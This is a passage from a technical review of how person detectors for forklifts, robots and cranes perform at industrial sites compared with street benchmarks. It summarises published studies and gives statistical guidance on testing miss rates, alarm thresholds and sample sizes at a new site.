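| What hides people | Cars and other pedestrians | Shelves, carts, loads, vehicles |

The viewing angle can change the most. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala, 2026) used a sensor 2.94 m above the floor of an indoor workspace. That sensor views the head of a 1.73 m tall person from about 50 degrees above horizontal when the person stands 1 m to the side, and from 15 degrees at 4.5 m. A camera on a car views a pedestrian 20 m ahead from almost level.

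People also appear much larger. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (Haug, Stippel and colleagues, 2026) simulates a meeting between a warehouse robot and a worker, who is 2 to 3 m ahead at the three moments described in detail. At 2.5 m, a 1.8 m person appears 360 pixels tall to a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, about seven times the 50-pixel minimum for the "Reasonable" subset. Closer than about 1.9 m, the person no longer fits in an image 480 pixels high.

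Light can vary a lot within one building. Savas and Hinckeldeyn (2022) re-examined LOCO, a public set of photos from five working warehouses. In some photos the sun shines through a window into the lens, and others were taken in shady corners. Pallet colours also differ between the warehouses, so the background a detector has learned in one may not match the background in the next.

### The Bosch warehouse test

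The fullest comparison comes from researchers at Bosch. Linder, Vaskevicius and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics*, recorded more than 55 hours of data with mobile robots and labelled two scenes from a food factory's warehouse. The robot carried three sensors:

- a 2D safety laser close to the floor, which scans one horizontal slice at leg height
- a 3D lidar, which scans all around the robot
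- a Kinect v2, which records colour and distance (an RGB-D camera) and covers about 86 degrees

In the open hall, the robot stood still while many people moved around it. Some pushed carts or pallet trucks, and some sat or knelt. In the storage room, the robot drove through a narrow space with one or two people, who were always upright and often close to shelves or walls.

Linder and colleagues compared positions on the floor because not every detector draws a box. They counted a detection as correct if it lay within 0.5 m of the nearest labelled person. They scored detectors by average precision (AP), but this matching rule makes their figures not comparable with AP from street images. They left out everyone outside the Kinect's view and everyone who returned fewer than seven lidar points, so the most hidden people don't affect the score, as on the street benchmarks.

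These are the results before any training on local data. DROW is a set of laser scans from an elderly care facility.

| Detector | Sensor | Training data | Open hall | Storage room | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical leg detector | 2D laser | DROW | 56.0 | 47.4 | 50.7 |
| Classical leg detector with tracking | 2D laser | DROW | 67.4 | 84.6 | 72.2 |
| DROW3x | 2D laser | DROW | 72.7 | 91.3 | 78.4 |
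| DR-SPAAM | 2D laser | DROW | 74.4 | 91.2 | 79.8 |
| Object3D | 3D lidar | Private | 77.1 | 12.6 | 52.6 |
| PartA2-Net | 3D lidar | KITTI | 87.8 | 67.0 | 83.5 |
| PointPillars | 3D lidar | KITTI | 77.5 | 72.8 | 76.3 |
| SECOND | 3D lidar | KITTI | 82.3 | 87.5 | 84.1 |
| SECOND-DV | 3D lidar | KITTI | 82.9 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| PCL + HOG-SVM | RGB-D | Private | 70.7 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| Mobility Aids | RGB-D | Private | 54.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 |
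| RGB-D Pose 3D | RGB-D | Private | 60.3 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
| YOLO v3 with simple depth | RGB-D | COCO | 68.7 | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| RGB-D YOLO | RGB-D | COCO and synthetic images | 91.1 | 99.0 | 93.5 |

A buyer who chose between these lidar detectors by their driving benchmark results would have picked the wrong one for the warehouse. PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns, had beaten SECOND, which divides space into small cubes, on the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes. In the warehouse, SECOND did better in both scenes and scored 84.1 overall, compared with 76.3 for PointPillars.

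A detector's score in one part of the building could also be a poor guide to its score in another. Of the KITTI-trained detectors, PartA2-Net scored highest in the open hall (87.8) and lowest in the storage room (67.0). It still found the people in the storage room but produced more false positives, and Linder and colleagues suspect that it doesn't generalise from open outdoor scenes to cluttered rooms. Each false positive also lowers precision more when only one or two people are in view. But SECOND scored higher in the storage room than in the hall, with the same few people to find.

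Object3D fell from 77.1 to 12.6. It groups neighbouring points into clusters, then classifies each cluster as a person or not. When someone stood next to a wall or the robot's own handlebar, their points merged with it, so there was no separate cluster for the person to be classified.

The 2D lasers had the opposite pattern. DR-SPAAM reached 91.2 in the storage room, ahead of every KITTI-trained lidar detector, although it was trained on data from a care home. It reached 74.4 in the hall, where carts, brooms and the forks of other vehicles blocked the view of people's legs.

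RGB-D YOLO did best in the storage room and overall, without training on any real images from a warehouse. Linder and colleagues conclude that strong RGB-D detectors have no problem with unusual protective clothing if pre-trained on a large set of real photos such as COCO. This is encouraging for a site where everyone wears a uniform, but Linder and colleagues give no separate score for people in protective clothing. They also designed RGB-D YOLO themselves and had already compared it with other detectors on part of the same data.

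YOLO v3 also started from COCO, but reached only 68.7 in the hall. Linder and colleagues attribute this to how it estimates distance, by sampling the depth readings inside the person's box. If a cart covers most of the box, the detector can find the person but place them at the cart's distance. Under the 0.5 m rule, this counts as both a miss and a false positive. The error matters for a truck that slows down according to distance, but a truck that stops for anyone in view would still stop.

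### Other moves without local training

Yan, Schreiberhuber and colleagues built a cleaning robot for large public buildings. In *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* (2020), they trained a lidar classifier on scans from a university atrium, with 968 examples of people and 968 of other things. They then tested it in an airport, a warehouse and a supermarket, and called its ability to generalise "extremely limited".

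They give two reasons. The backgrounds differed from those in the atrium, and the warehouse workers' clothes reflected the laser differently from everyday clothes. Reflection strength was the classifier's most informative feature. The effect of work clothing therefore depends on what the detector measures, so the Bosch finding about COCO may not hold for lidar.

Yan and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no training. It accepts any cluster of points between 0.2 and 1 m wide and deep and between 0.5 and 2 m high.

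| Building | Share of labelled people found | Share of detections that were people |
|---|---|---|
| University atrium | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Airport | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Warehouse | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Supermarket | 0.85 | 0.31 |

The rule worked about equally well in all four buildings because it was not learned from training data, but even in the warehouse more than half of its detections were false. Yan and colleagues consider this acceptable for a cleaning robot. The warehouse was also easy, with a simple layout and only five people. The rule would miss a person lying flat, who is less than half a metre high.

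Jayawickrama and colleagues also tested lidar detectors trained only on driving data, using scans from their crane. PointPillars and PV-RCNN, a detector with a second refining stage, found no one. SECOND found 52% of the people within 5 m, and VoxelNeXt, a newer design, found 43%. SECOND did worst near the point directly below the sensor, finding only 29% of the people within 1 m of it. The view there differs most from a car's, so the viewing angle is a likely cause.

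One such test did use ordinary colour cameras. Nousi, Mpampis and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Dataset for Evaluating and Alleviating Domain Shift for Human Detection*, mounted wide-angle cameras on the front and back of a farm robot. They labelled 805 images, 158 of which contained people. They ran four detector designs on the test images, each trained either on COCO or on the smaller PASCAL VOC.

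| Detector | VOC-trained, images with people | VOC-trained, all images | COCO-trained, images with people | COCO-trained, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 53.5 | 42.2 | 80.3 | 70.1 |
| SSD with MobileNet | 40.8 | 18.8 | 60.7 | 42.3 |
| CenterNet | 43.4 | 28.6 | 63.1 | 54.8 |
| YOLO v3 | 63.4 | 60.9 | 78.9 | 74.7 |

Nousi and colleagues label these scores "precision", but they are probably AP at an IoU of 0.5, which the standard COCO scoring software prints. On the full set of images, detectors trained on COCO scored 14 to 28 points higher than detectors of the same design trained on VOC. Nousi and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of people in COCO, some of them only 10 pixels tall.

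Images without people can only add false alarms, and including them lowered the scores by 2.5 to 22 points. The COCO-trained SSD was slightly ahead of YOLO v3 on images with people, but YOLO v3 led by 4.6 points once the empty fields were included. A supplier who tests only on images with people can therefore make a detector look better than it would on a quiet site.

### What training on local data adds

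Labelling people at a site takes time, and in lidar scans it takes even longer because somebody has to fit a 3D box around each person. Linder and colleagues avoided this by letting their camera detector do the labelling:

1. The robot recorded camera images and lidar scans at about the same moment.
2. RGB-D YOLO drew 3D boxes around the people in the camera images.
3. Software transferred each box to the matching lidar scan, using the known positions of the two sensors, and discarded boxes that contained no lidar points.
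4. SECOND-DV, a version of SECOND that loses fewer of the lidar's points, trained from scratch on about 27,000 of these frames.

| SECOND-DV | Open hall | Storage room | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hand-labelled KITTI scans | 82.9 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Trained on automatically labelled warehouse scans | 94.4 | 97.9 | 93.9 |

The overall gain is 7.9 points, although the paper's text gives it as 6.9. In the hall, the retrained detector found more people than the camera detector that had supplied its labels. A site with only colour cameras could try the same idea by using a large, slow detector to label footage for a small, fast one, but any people the large detector consistently misses would count as background.

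The gain is smaller on a measure that is closer to actual use. F1 combines precision and recall into one number at a single confidence threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With the best threshold for each room, F1 stayed at 0.88 in the hall and rose from 0.87 to 0.94 in the storage room. But with one threshold for both rooms, F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.87. The best threshold must therefore differ between the rooms, so a site that retrains a detector may have to set the threshold separately for each area.

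Using more sensors did not necessarily help either. When Linder and colleagues pooled the detections from the 2D laser, the retrained lidar detector and RGB-D YOLO, F1 was 0.89, compared with 0.94 for RGB-D YOLO alone, because the weaker detectors added false positives.

The Bosch results come from two hand-picked, labelled scenes that total three minutes, about 0.1% of what the robots recorded. The 27,000 training frames came from the same warehouse at other times, so they showed the same racks and probably some of the same workers. The test shows how well local training can work at the site that supplied the data, but not how well the detector would work in another warehouse.

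Nousi and colleagues measured which kind of local image is worth collecting. They took the COCO-trained SSD and trained it further on empty field images, on images with people, or on both. They then repeated the experiment with COCO's images of people mixed in. These are the scores on all test images:

| Further training data | AP | AP at an IoU of 0.5 | Recall | AP on COCO's people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
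| None | 44.8 | 70.1 | 55.4 | 37.0 |
| Empty images | 48.6 | 78.9 | 55.5 | – |
| Images with people | 56.7 | 89.3 | 63.2 | – |
| Both | 56.5 | 90.9 | 63.3 | – |
| Empty images and COCO | 49.1 | 79.4 | 53.5 | 36.4 |
| Images with people and COCO | 61.9 | 94.3 | 67.0 | 34.9 |
| Both and COCO | 60.7 | 93.9 | 70.1 | 36.8 |

Training on empty images raised AP at an IoU of 0.5 by nearly 9 points and left recall unchanged, so the detector got better at ignoring the field but not at finding people. Nobody has to draw boxes on these images, though somebody still has to check that they are empty. Nousi and colleagues warn that training on background alone can quickly make a detector worse at finding people, and they recommend a small learning rate and few training steps.

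The detector found more people only after it was trained on labelled images of people in the field. Those images also contain plenty of background, which is probably why adding images without people made little difference. Mixing in COCO images helped further and kept the detector's accuracy on COCO within about 2 points of its starting value. This is a reason for a supplier who wants to use one detector at several sites to keep the old data in the training set.

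The recall figures look low probably because they are averages over ten overlap (IoU) limits, from 0.50 to 0.95. The detector could not have reached an AP of 70.1 at an IoU of 0.5 by finding only 55.4% of the people, so it must have found at least 70% of them at that limit. Nousi and colleagues don't describe how they divided the images between training and testing. All the labelled images come from one of two recording occasions, so the same people and fields may appear in both sets, and the measured gains from local training could be too high.

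The crane study used the least local data. Jayawickrama and colleagues started from detectors trained on driving data and trained them further on 29 labelled scans of three people. They then tested on 76 scans of ten other people in the same workspace. These are the results within 5 m of the sensor:

| Detector | Recall before | Recall after | AP before | AP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
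| VoxelNeXt | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| PointPillars | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.45 |
| PV-RCNN | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Voxel R-CNN | – | 0.08 | – | 0.07 |

Voxel R-CNN has no "before" score because its published version was trained to detect only cars. After training on the same 29 scans, SECOND was fairly good, but three of the other detectors missed more than half of the people, so local training does not make up for a poor choice of design. SECOND beat PointPillars, as it had in the Bosch warehouse. VoxelNeXt did better than SECOND close to the sensor, finding 98% of the people within 2 m compared with 89%.

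Under the lenient matching rule, a detection counted as correct if its box, seen from above, had an IoU of at least 0.10 with the labelled one. For boxes of 0.8 by 0.6 m, the size the researchers preset, a detection can be 0.65 m off along the longer side and still pass. SECOND's correct boxes had an average IoU of 0.54 with the labels, so most were much closer than that. Even with this rule, and after local training, SECOND missed 15% of the people in the scans.

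### A transfer from laboratory to warehouse that worked

Local training is not always necessary. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, trained detectors in an Amazon laboratory and used them in a working warehouse without retraining. Their detectors look for faults in the forks of a lift that carries goods between floors, not for people.

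The researchers tried to make the warehouse images resemble the laboratory ones. They chose a frontal camera view that showed a single fork against the lift's wall. The system took a picture only when a fork moved through a marked area of the image, so the fork was always in about the same place. They trained three models on 5,866 laboratory images, then tested them on 1,467 other laboratory images and on 1,089 images from the warehouse (Facility B).

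| Model | Laboratory (mean AP) | Facility B (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 3.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 63.4% |

The laboratory scores were within 1.2 points of each other, but in the warehouse one model classified nearly every fork as faulty. The researchers credit Grounding DINO's success to its transformer backbone, but the three models differ in other ways too. Grounding DINO is an open-vocabulary detector, and such detectors usually have much broader pre-training, which could explain the result equally well.

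The 93.4% accuracy also may not show whether the models would catch a bent fork. For each model, the accuracy and the false-positive rate add up to 100%, as they would if every fork in the test was sound. If so, the test measured only how often the models raised false alarms at Facility B. All the images came from 20 forks in one lift.

At another warehouse, Facility A, the transfer failed before any model ran because wiring prevented the researchers from placing a camera near the floor, and a fisheye camera in another position could not see all the parts of the fork. They estimated that covering the varied backgrounds there would take more than 100,000 training images. This method would be much harder to use for finding people from a forklift, because the forklift's camera moves through the whole site, while a camera fixed to a lift can repeat its laboratory view when the building allows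 it.

### Cameras on forklifts, mobile robots and building sites

There is little public evidence on how well detectors find people at industrial sites. The Bosch study tested on three minutes of recordings, the floor-scrubber study on 415 labelled people per building, the farm study on part of a set of 158 images with people, and the crane study on 76 scans. Only the farm study evaluated detectors that use just a colour camera, the kind many buyers will be offered.

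More recent papers on industrial cameras don't fill the gap. The closest is *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* (De Coninck, Gamba and colleagues, 2025), which uses 1,800 frames from an active warehouse where automated trucks operate. A pre-trained YOLOv11 detector drew the boxes, and people then checked them. The detector under test was also a pre-trained YOLOv11. Anyone the labelling detector missed would have had no box unless a reviewer noticed. De Coninck and colleagues say this labelling raised the baseline accuracy.

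They were mainly interested in a filter that disguises workers before the images reach the detector. With strong disguise, mean AP at an IoU of 0.5 was about 0.6, compared with less than 0.2 for ordinary blurring. The filter reduced accuracy most for people who appear small. If workers or a works council insist on such a filter, the detector's scores on unfiltered images no longer apply.

*Learning-Based Vision Systems for Semi-Autonomous Forklift Operation in Industrial Warehouse Environments* (Sutar, Maheshwari and Mittal, 2025) reports up to 95% accuracy, but that figure is for pallets, not people. For mobile robots, Haug and colleagues show results from one 25-second encounter with one virtual worker in a simulated warehouse, and give no miss rate. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) uses real video of pedestrians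 but simulates the robot positions, and the laboratory study it follows up had one participant.

More data is available for building sites. *HCDN* (2024) describes MOCS, a dataset of 41,668 images from 174 sites. On it, 15 detectors reached a mean AP of about 40% over all kinds of object, which doesn't show how well they found workers. *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (2026) trains a small YOLOv11 on public images with 3,527 labelled workers, but tests it within the same dataset, on 10% of the images. In *Monocular 2D Camera-based Proximity Monitoring for Human-Machine Collision Warning on Construction Sites* (2023), the test scene and its workers were new to the detector, but both were computer-generated.

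One result for ceiling cameras is more hopeful. In *Large-Scale Person Detection and Localization using Overhead Fisheye Cameras* (2023), a detector trained on overhead images had a mean AP of 49.3 in places it had trained on and 44.9 in new ones. This suggests that a detector trained on the right camera angle loses fairly little accuracy in a new room, although there was no control to show whether the new rooms were harder. The paper doesn't describe any of the places as an industrial site. *Panoramic Distortion-Aware Tokenization for Person Detection and Localization in Overhead Fisheye Images* (2025) lists factory safety as a use for its detector, but the test images come from places such as offices, stores and exhibition rooms.

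LOCO is the closest thing to a public test across warehouses, because its photos are sorted by building. Savas and Hinckeldeyn trained on four of its warehouses and reached a mean AP of 64.5% on the fifth, after more than 35 training runs with different settings. But LOCO's labels cover only pallets, two kinds of container, forklifts and pallet trucks. People appear in the photos with their faces disguised, and nobody has published boxes for them. Drawing those boxes on its 5,097 images would let buyers compare how well camera detectors find people in warehouses they weren't trained on.

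## Testing a detector at the new site

There is no public test across warehouses, so a buyer has to test the detector at the site. The tester needs to choose the threshold and labelling rules before seeing the results, because someone who has already seen them can nearly always find a threshold or rule that improves them.

1. Describe in writing where, when and for whom the detector must work.
2. Choose the confidence threshold and the alarm rule on a separate recording, then freeze them.
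3. Record people on every shift, in every zone, in all the usual clothing and at every distance that matters.
4. Label them by one written rule.
5. Count the misses per encounter (one person's passage through the zone where the detector must find them), and report them by group as well as on average.
6. Test again when the site or the software changes.

### Where, when and for whom

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents these steps for SMIRK, a car emergency brake that exists only in a simulator. Its developers first wrote down the operating conditions: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. They then set numerical requirements, such as missing no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.

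The test description for a warehouse should name the zones, the shifts, the trucks' top speed, and the clothing and postures that occur there, including pickers kneeling at the lowest shelf and drivers who have stepped off their trucks. The test gives no evidence about anyone the description leaves out.

How far away the detector must find people depends on the truck's stopping distance. Feifel and colleagues add the distance covered during 0.4 seconds of processing, the braking distance at a friction coefficient of 0.3, and a 2 m margin. For a truck moving at 3 m/s, that gives 1.2 + 1.5 + 2, or about 4.7 m from the front of the truck. A site should replace these values with its own measurements, since a loaded truck may brake less well.

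One of SMIRK's requirements shows why the wording must be final before anyone sees results. In the written list, at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images may have two or more misses. In the results table, the limit has become 3%. The independent test gave 2.3%, which the developers count as meeting the requirement, although it fails the version in the list.

### Setting the threshold

Benchmarks count false positives per image (FPPI), but people at a site experience false alarms per minute:

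false boxes per minute = FPPI × images per second × 60

At 10 images a second, the benchmark range of 0.01 to 1 FPPI means 6 to 600 false boxes a minute. A site that can tolerate only one false box per eight-hour shift needs about 0.0000035 FPPI, nearly 3,000 times lower than the benchmark's lowest rate. Published scores therefore don't show how many people the detector would miss at the threshold such a site needs.

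False boxes tend to come in runs, so their count somewhat overstates the problem. A jacket on a hook that stays in view for a minute can cause 600 false boxes but only one stop. Testers should count separate false alarms as well as boxes.

A threshold chosen on one set of images may not keep the same false-positive rate on another. SMIRK's developers chose a threshold of 0.448 to hold false positives to 0.1% per image, or 0.6 a minute at 10 images a second. On two later test sets from the same simulator, the false-positive rates within 80 m were 0.42% and 0.21%. Most of the extra false positives in the first set came from cones and spheres, which hadn't appeared in the development images.

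A site also cannot copy the threshold from another version of the same detector. Feifel and colleagues looked for the highest threshold at which each of their 44 detectors missed none of the 348 clearly visible people nearest the car. This threshold varied greatly even between training runs of the same design, and seven detectors missed someone at every threshold down to 0.01. Even the best detector on this test produced 0.48 false boxes per image that were unrelated to any person, or 288 a minute at 10 images a second.

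Feifel and colleagues chose these thresholds on the same images they report, so the absence of misses is not a test result. At a site, the tester should choose the threshold using a few days of recordings, then test it unchanged on other days with other people. The threshold may differ between areas, as it did between the two rooms in the Bosch warehouse test, but each area's threshold must stay fixed during the test.

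### Requiring several frames

Most systems stop a truck only after the detector has found a person in several images, which removes many false alarms but delays the stop. The table shows this trade-off for an invented detector that finds a person in 80% of images and produces 0.01 false boxes per image, always in the same spot. It assumes 10 images a second, each independent of the one before.

| Alarm rule | Average delay after the first image | Distance covered at 3 m/s | People with no alarm within 10 images | False alarms |
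|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 image | 0.03 s | 0.1 m | 1 in 10 million | 6 a minute |
| 2 of the last 3 images | 0.16 s | 0.5 m | 1 in 4,800 | 1 every 8 minutes |
| 3 images in a row | 0.38 s | 1.1 m | 1 in 23 | 1 every 28 hours |

The third rule nearly eliminates false alarms, but it adds a metre to the distance at which the detector must first see someone, and about 4% of people get no alarm within the first second. The middle rule is often a reasonable compromise. In practice, all three rules do worse than the figures in the table because the images are not independent. The detector may mistake the jacket on the hook for a person in every image, and none of these rules would prevent that false alarm. It may also miss a worker kneeling behind a pallet in every image.

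The detector itself can also add delay. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) compared ordinary detectors with ones that combine information from several frames in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*. One multi-frame method raised mean average precision from 0.642 to 0.675, but its average delay before finding a new object rose from 9.0 to 10.2 frames because its confidence in an object built up slowly. Average precision doesn't penalise the delay, because a detector that finds someone only in the second half of their appearance can score the same as one that finds them in every other frame.

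Many systems also use a tracker, software that links a person's boxes from frame to frame and can predict their position when the detector loses them. Buyers shouldn't rely on it for long gaps. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) tested seven trackers on the same lidar detections of pedestrians on a university campus. After one second without detections, the best tracker had the right person in the right place in 45.4% of cases, the next best in 37.0%, and the other five in less than 1%. The test is strict, because the predicted 3D box must overlap the person's true box at every moment, while a truck may only need to detect that somebody is there. Several trackers also fell below 10 updates a second in crowded scenes on a small computer, which delays the alarm further.

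Loosening the alarm rule doesn't necessarily recover the people a system misses. *GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026) examined trackers that count people crossing a line in crowded video. Removing all the later checks from one system recovered only a few of the missed crossings by people who were mostly hidden, while the share of its reports that were correct fell from about 96% to 77%. The system had never produced a usable track for most of the people it missed.

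### Recording and labelling

Testing every combination of three shifts, six zones, four kinds of clothing, four distances and four postures would take 1,152 scenes. SMIRK's developers shortened a similar list with pairwise testing, in which every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Pairwise testing could cover the warehouse list in as few as 24 scenes, though it usually takes somewhat more. These scenes would show whether any pair of conditions causes obvious trouble, but one or two encounters per pair are far too few to estimate a miss rate.

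Footage of normal work will include plenty of people walking upright in good light. Staff have to act out the rare cases, such as lying on the floor or stepping out from behind a rack, with the truck stationary or under someone's control. Counting false alarms also requires footage from empty shifts.

People entering the camera's view need particular attention in testing. Images with a person touching the edge made up 0.6% of SMIRK's internal test but 88% of the misses. The detector found 78% of these people, compared with 99.9% of all pedestrians. In a warehouse, the same situation arises when someone comes round the end of a rack.

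The labelling rule should specify who counts as a person (for example, whether a driver inside a cab does), where an encounter begins and ends, how to draw a box when part of the body is hidden, and what to do in doubtful cases. Two people should label a sample separately, because hidden people are hard for human labellers too. In a study by He and colleagues, two annotators checked 34 crossings from the reference list by people who were mostly hidden, and initially both agreed with the list on only 18. ByteTrack, a well-known tracker, missed 8 of those 18, so unclear labels don't explain all its misses.

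The annotators in that study then discussed their disagreements on a screen that displayed an AI system's answers, so their first judgments are better evidence than their later ones. At a site, labellers shouldn't see the detector's boxes until they have finished labelling.

### Why the encounter is the unit

Detectors with the same miss rate per image can differ in how long they miss the same person. A detector that misses each worker in one image in five at random finds everyone within a second or so. Another might find four workers in five in every image and never find the fifth. *The missing link* (2021), which describes how to build a safety case for perception in automated driving, also explains that hazards arise from sequences of errors, while a detector's error rates refer to single frames. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust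 Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection.

Testers should judge each encounter between a truck and a person as a whole. They could count it as a miss if the alarm comes too late for the truck to stop, or if the detector loses the person for more than half a second while the person is inside the zone. The half-second limit is only an example, and the right value depends on the truck's speed.

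Detectors miss an object in consecutive frames more often than they would if each frame were an independent chance to find it. Mao and colleagues estimated that if one detector, Faster R-CNN, had the same chance of finding a new object in every frame, it would need more than 100 frames for 0.4% of objects. It actually needed that many for 3.6%. Very small, blurred or heavily hidden objects stayed hard to detect from frame to frame.

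Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of frames per person, and ρ measures how similar the results are across frames of the same person. It ranges from 0, when every frame adds independent information, to 1, when all frames of a person give the same result. If a tester records 100 people with 100 frames each and ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.8 = 80.2. The 10,000 frames then give as much information as 10,000 ÷ 80.2, or about 125, independent observations.

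Filming each of them for 1,000 frames instead would still give only about 125. Filming more people would help, but filming the same people for longer would add almost nothing.

The same correction applies to encounters, which matters at a site with few staff. If 15 workers each pass the truck 20 times and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 300 encounters give about as much information as 45 independent ones. When the same person walks the same route in the same jacket, each pass partly repeats the last. Testers can reduce the problem by bringing in people from other departments and by varying clothing and routes.

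Testers can also estimate a margin of error for a miss rate by resampling the data many times in whole clusters, such as all of one worker's encounters, and measuring how much the miss rate varies. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados did this with whole video sequences.

### How many encounters a claim needs

Suppose a detector really misses 1% of encounters. Its chance of getting through n independent encounters without a miss is 0.99ⁿ. If the tester wants a detector that bad to pass no more than 5% of the time, the number of encounters must satisfy

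0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

At 95% confidence, 299 encounters without a miss support the claim that the miss rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of below 0.1% takes 2,995 encounters without a miss. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the general rule that the number needed is about 3 divided by the miss rate to be ruled out.

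A single miss makes the claim much more expensive:

| Misses allowed | Encounters for "below 1%" | Encounters for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

With one miss in 299 encounters, the tester can claim only that the miss rate is below about 1.6%. The tester should decide the number of encounters and the permitted misses before the test starts. Recording another 174 encounters after the miss, in order to use the second row, would give a detector that misses 1% a second chance to pass and raise its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the supplier retrains the detector because of the miss, the test has to start again with new encounters.

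A detector that misses only 0.1% of encounters still has a 26% chance of failing a 299-encounter test that allows no misses. A supplier who is confident of such a low miss rate may prefer to plan a test of 473 encounters that allows one miss.

These numbers assume independent encounters. For the 15 workers above, 300 encounters without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is below roughly 6%, not 1%. The 6% figure is approximate because the design effect is meant for averages, and a test without misses gives no way to estimate ρ.

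### Misses by group

An average score can hide a group of pedestrians that the detector usually misses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) calculates a separate miss rate for each posture and occlusion group at a fixed confidence threshold.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) did something similar in *CUBICS*, by weather and time of day, for the recent detector YOLOv12 on the driving dataset BDD100K. The table shows miss rates calculated from their counts.

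| Situation | Labelled people | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 35% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 35% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 42% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 77% |

The 22 people in fog have no visible effect on the average, and they are too few to estimate the miss rate in fog precisely. Even if the detector missed none of them, that would only support a claim that the miss rate is below about 13%. People in the same image also share the same fog, so the true uncertainty is greater than it would be for 22 independent cases.

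Each group that needs its own claim of below 1% must have 299 encounters at the site. One encounter can count for several groups, such as night shift, cold-store clothing and loading bay. The report should give counts as well as percentages, so a reader can see which groups are small.

### Dangerous and harmless errors

A missed person 40 m away matters less for a slow truck than one at 4 m. Feifel and colleagues group missed people by whether they were hidden by objects, by other people or by both, then split the clearly visible ones into those within the car's braking distance and those beyond it. They sort false positives into three groups: boxes of the wrong size on a real person, badly placed boxes near a person, and "ghost" detections with nobody there. They consider ghosts the most disruptive.

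A factory should make one change to this scheme and define the nearest, most important category by distance and movement instead of visibility. That category contains only clearly visible people, so it would leave out a worker half hidden by a rack 3 m from the truck. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) selects pedestrians by time to collision. In 17 of its 142 sequences, the detector missed a pedestrian completely or drew a box too inaccurate to count as a match.

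| What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|
| No alarm before the truck's last chance to stop | Dangerous miss |
| Alarm in time, then a gap longer than the limit while the person is in the zone | Dangerous miss |
| Missed person outside the zone, moving away | Minor miss, reported separately |
| Badly placed box, alarm in time | Harmless for stopping, but an error if the truck uses the box to measure distance |
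| Alarm with nobody there | False alarm |

Testers have to write down what separates a dangerous miss from a minor one before the test, because afterwards they could easily reclassify an embarrassing miss. Gottschalk and colleagues warn against discarding frames that look harmless, because fatal accidents with automated driving have begun in situations that people considered uncritical. The results should therefore include both the total number of misses and the number of dangerous ones.

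### How a site test can mislead

**Shared people, days or cameras.** Overlap between training and test data may have inflated the farm study's gains from local training. SMIRK's developers kept all the frames of a video sequence in the same set, used different simulated people in the development, internal test and final test data, and had engineers who had not built the detector run the final test. At a real site, the data should be split by worker and day, and also by camera if the claim covers new camera positions.

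Tuning a system's settings on the test data causes the same problem, even without any training. In the study by He and colleagues, a tracker called BASE found about 78% of the mostly hidden crossings on two test sequences, while three other trackers found 19% to 33%. But BASE's settings had been fitted on data that included those sequences, and it could use later frames, which a truck can't do. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of its lead would remain at a new site.

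A test with only easy encounters can overstate a detector's accuracy. Three other trackers from He and colleagues found 98% to 99% of clearly visible crossings on their development sequences but 39% to 47% of mostly hidden ones, so a test on an open floor would have made them look nearly perfect. Volunteers who know about the test may also walk more upright and more slowly than people at work, so part of the test should take place during ordinary shifts, with whatever notice and consent the workers are entitled to.

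When one detector labels the footage used to test another, as in De Coninck and colleagues' warehouse study, the test may not record an error if both miss the same person. Gottschalk and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors of different networks, even when the networks had different designs and training data. They tested simple image classification, so the correlation may differ for person detectors.

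With that correlation, if the labelling detector and the tested detector each miss 5% of people, about 3.1% of people are missed by both. Of every 100 people, 95 have labels, and the tested detector misses 1.9 of those, so its miss rate appears to be 2% instead of 5%. So somebody has to watch at least a random sample of the footage without any boxes drawn on it.

### Changes that call for a new test

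Deshmukh and colleagues list the changes that typically make detectors less accurate, including different lighting, sensors, layouts, object sizes and backgrounds. All of these can occur at a site after the detector has passed its test there.

| Change | What it affects | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A moved, tilted or replaced camera | The size and angle of every person | Everything, with new recordings |
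| New racks or a new layout | Backgrounds and hiding places | False alarms on an empty shift, and encounters in the changed zones |
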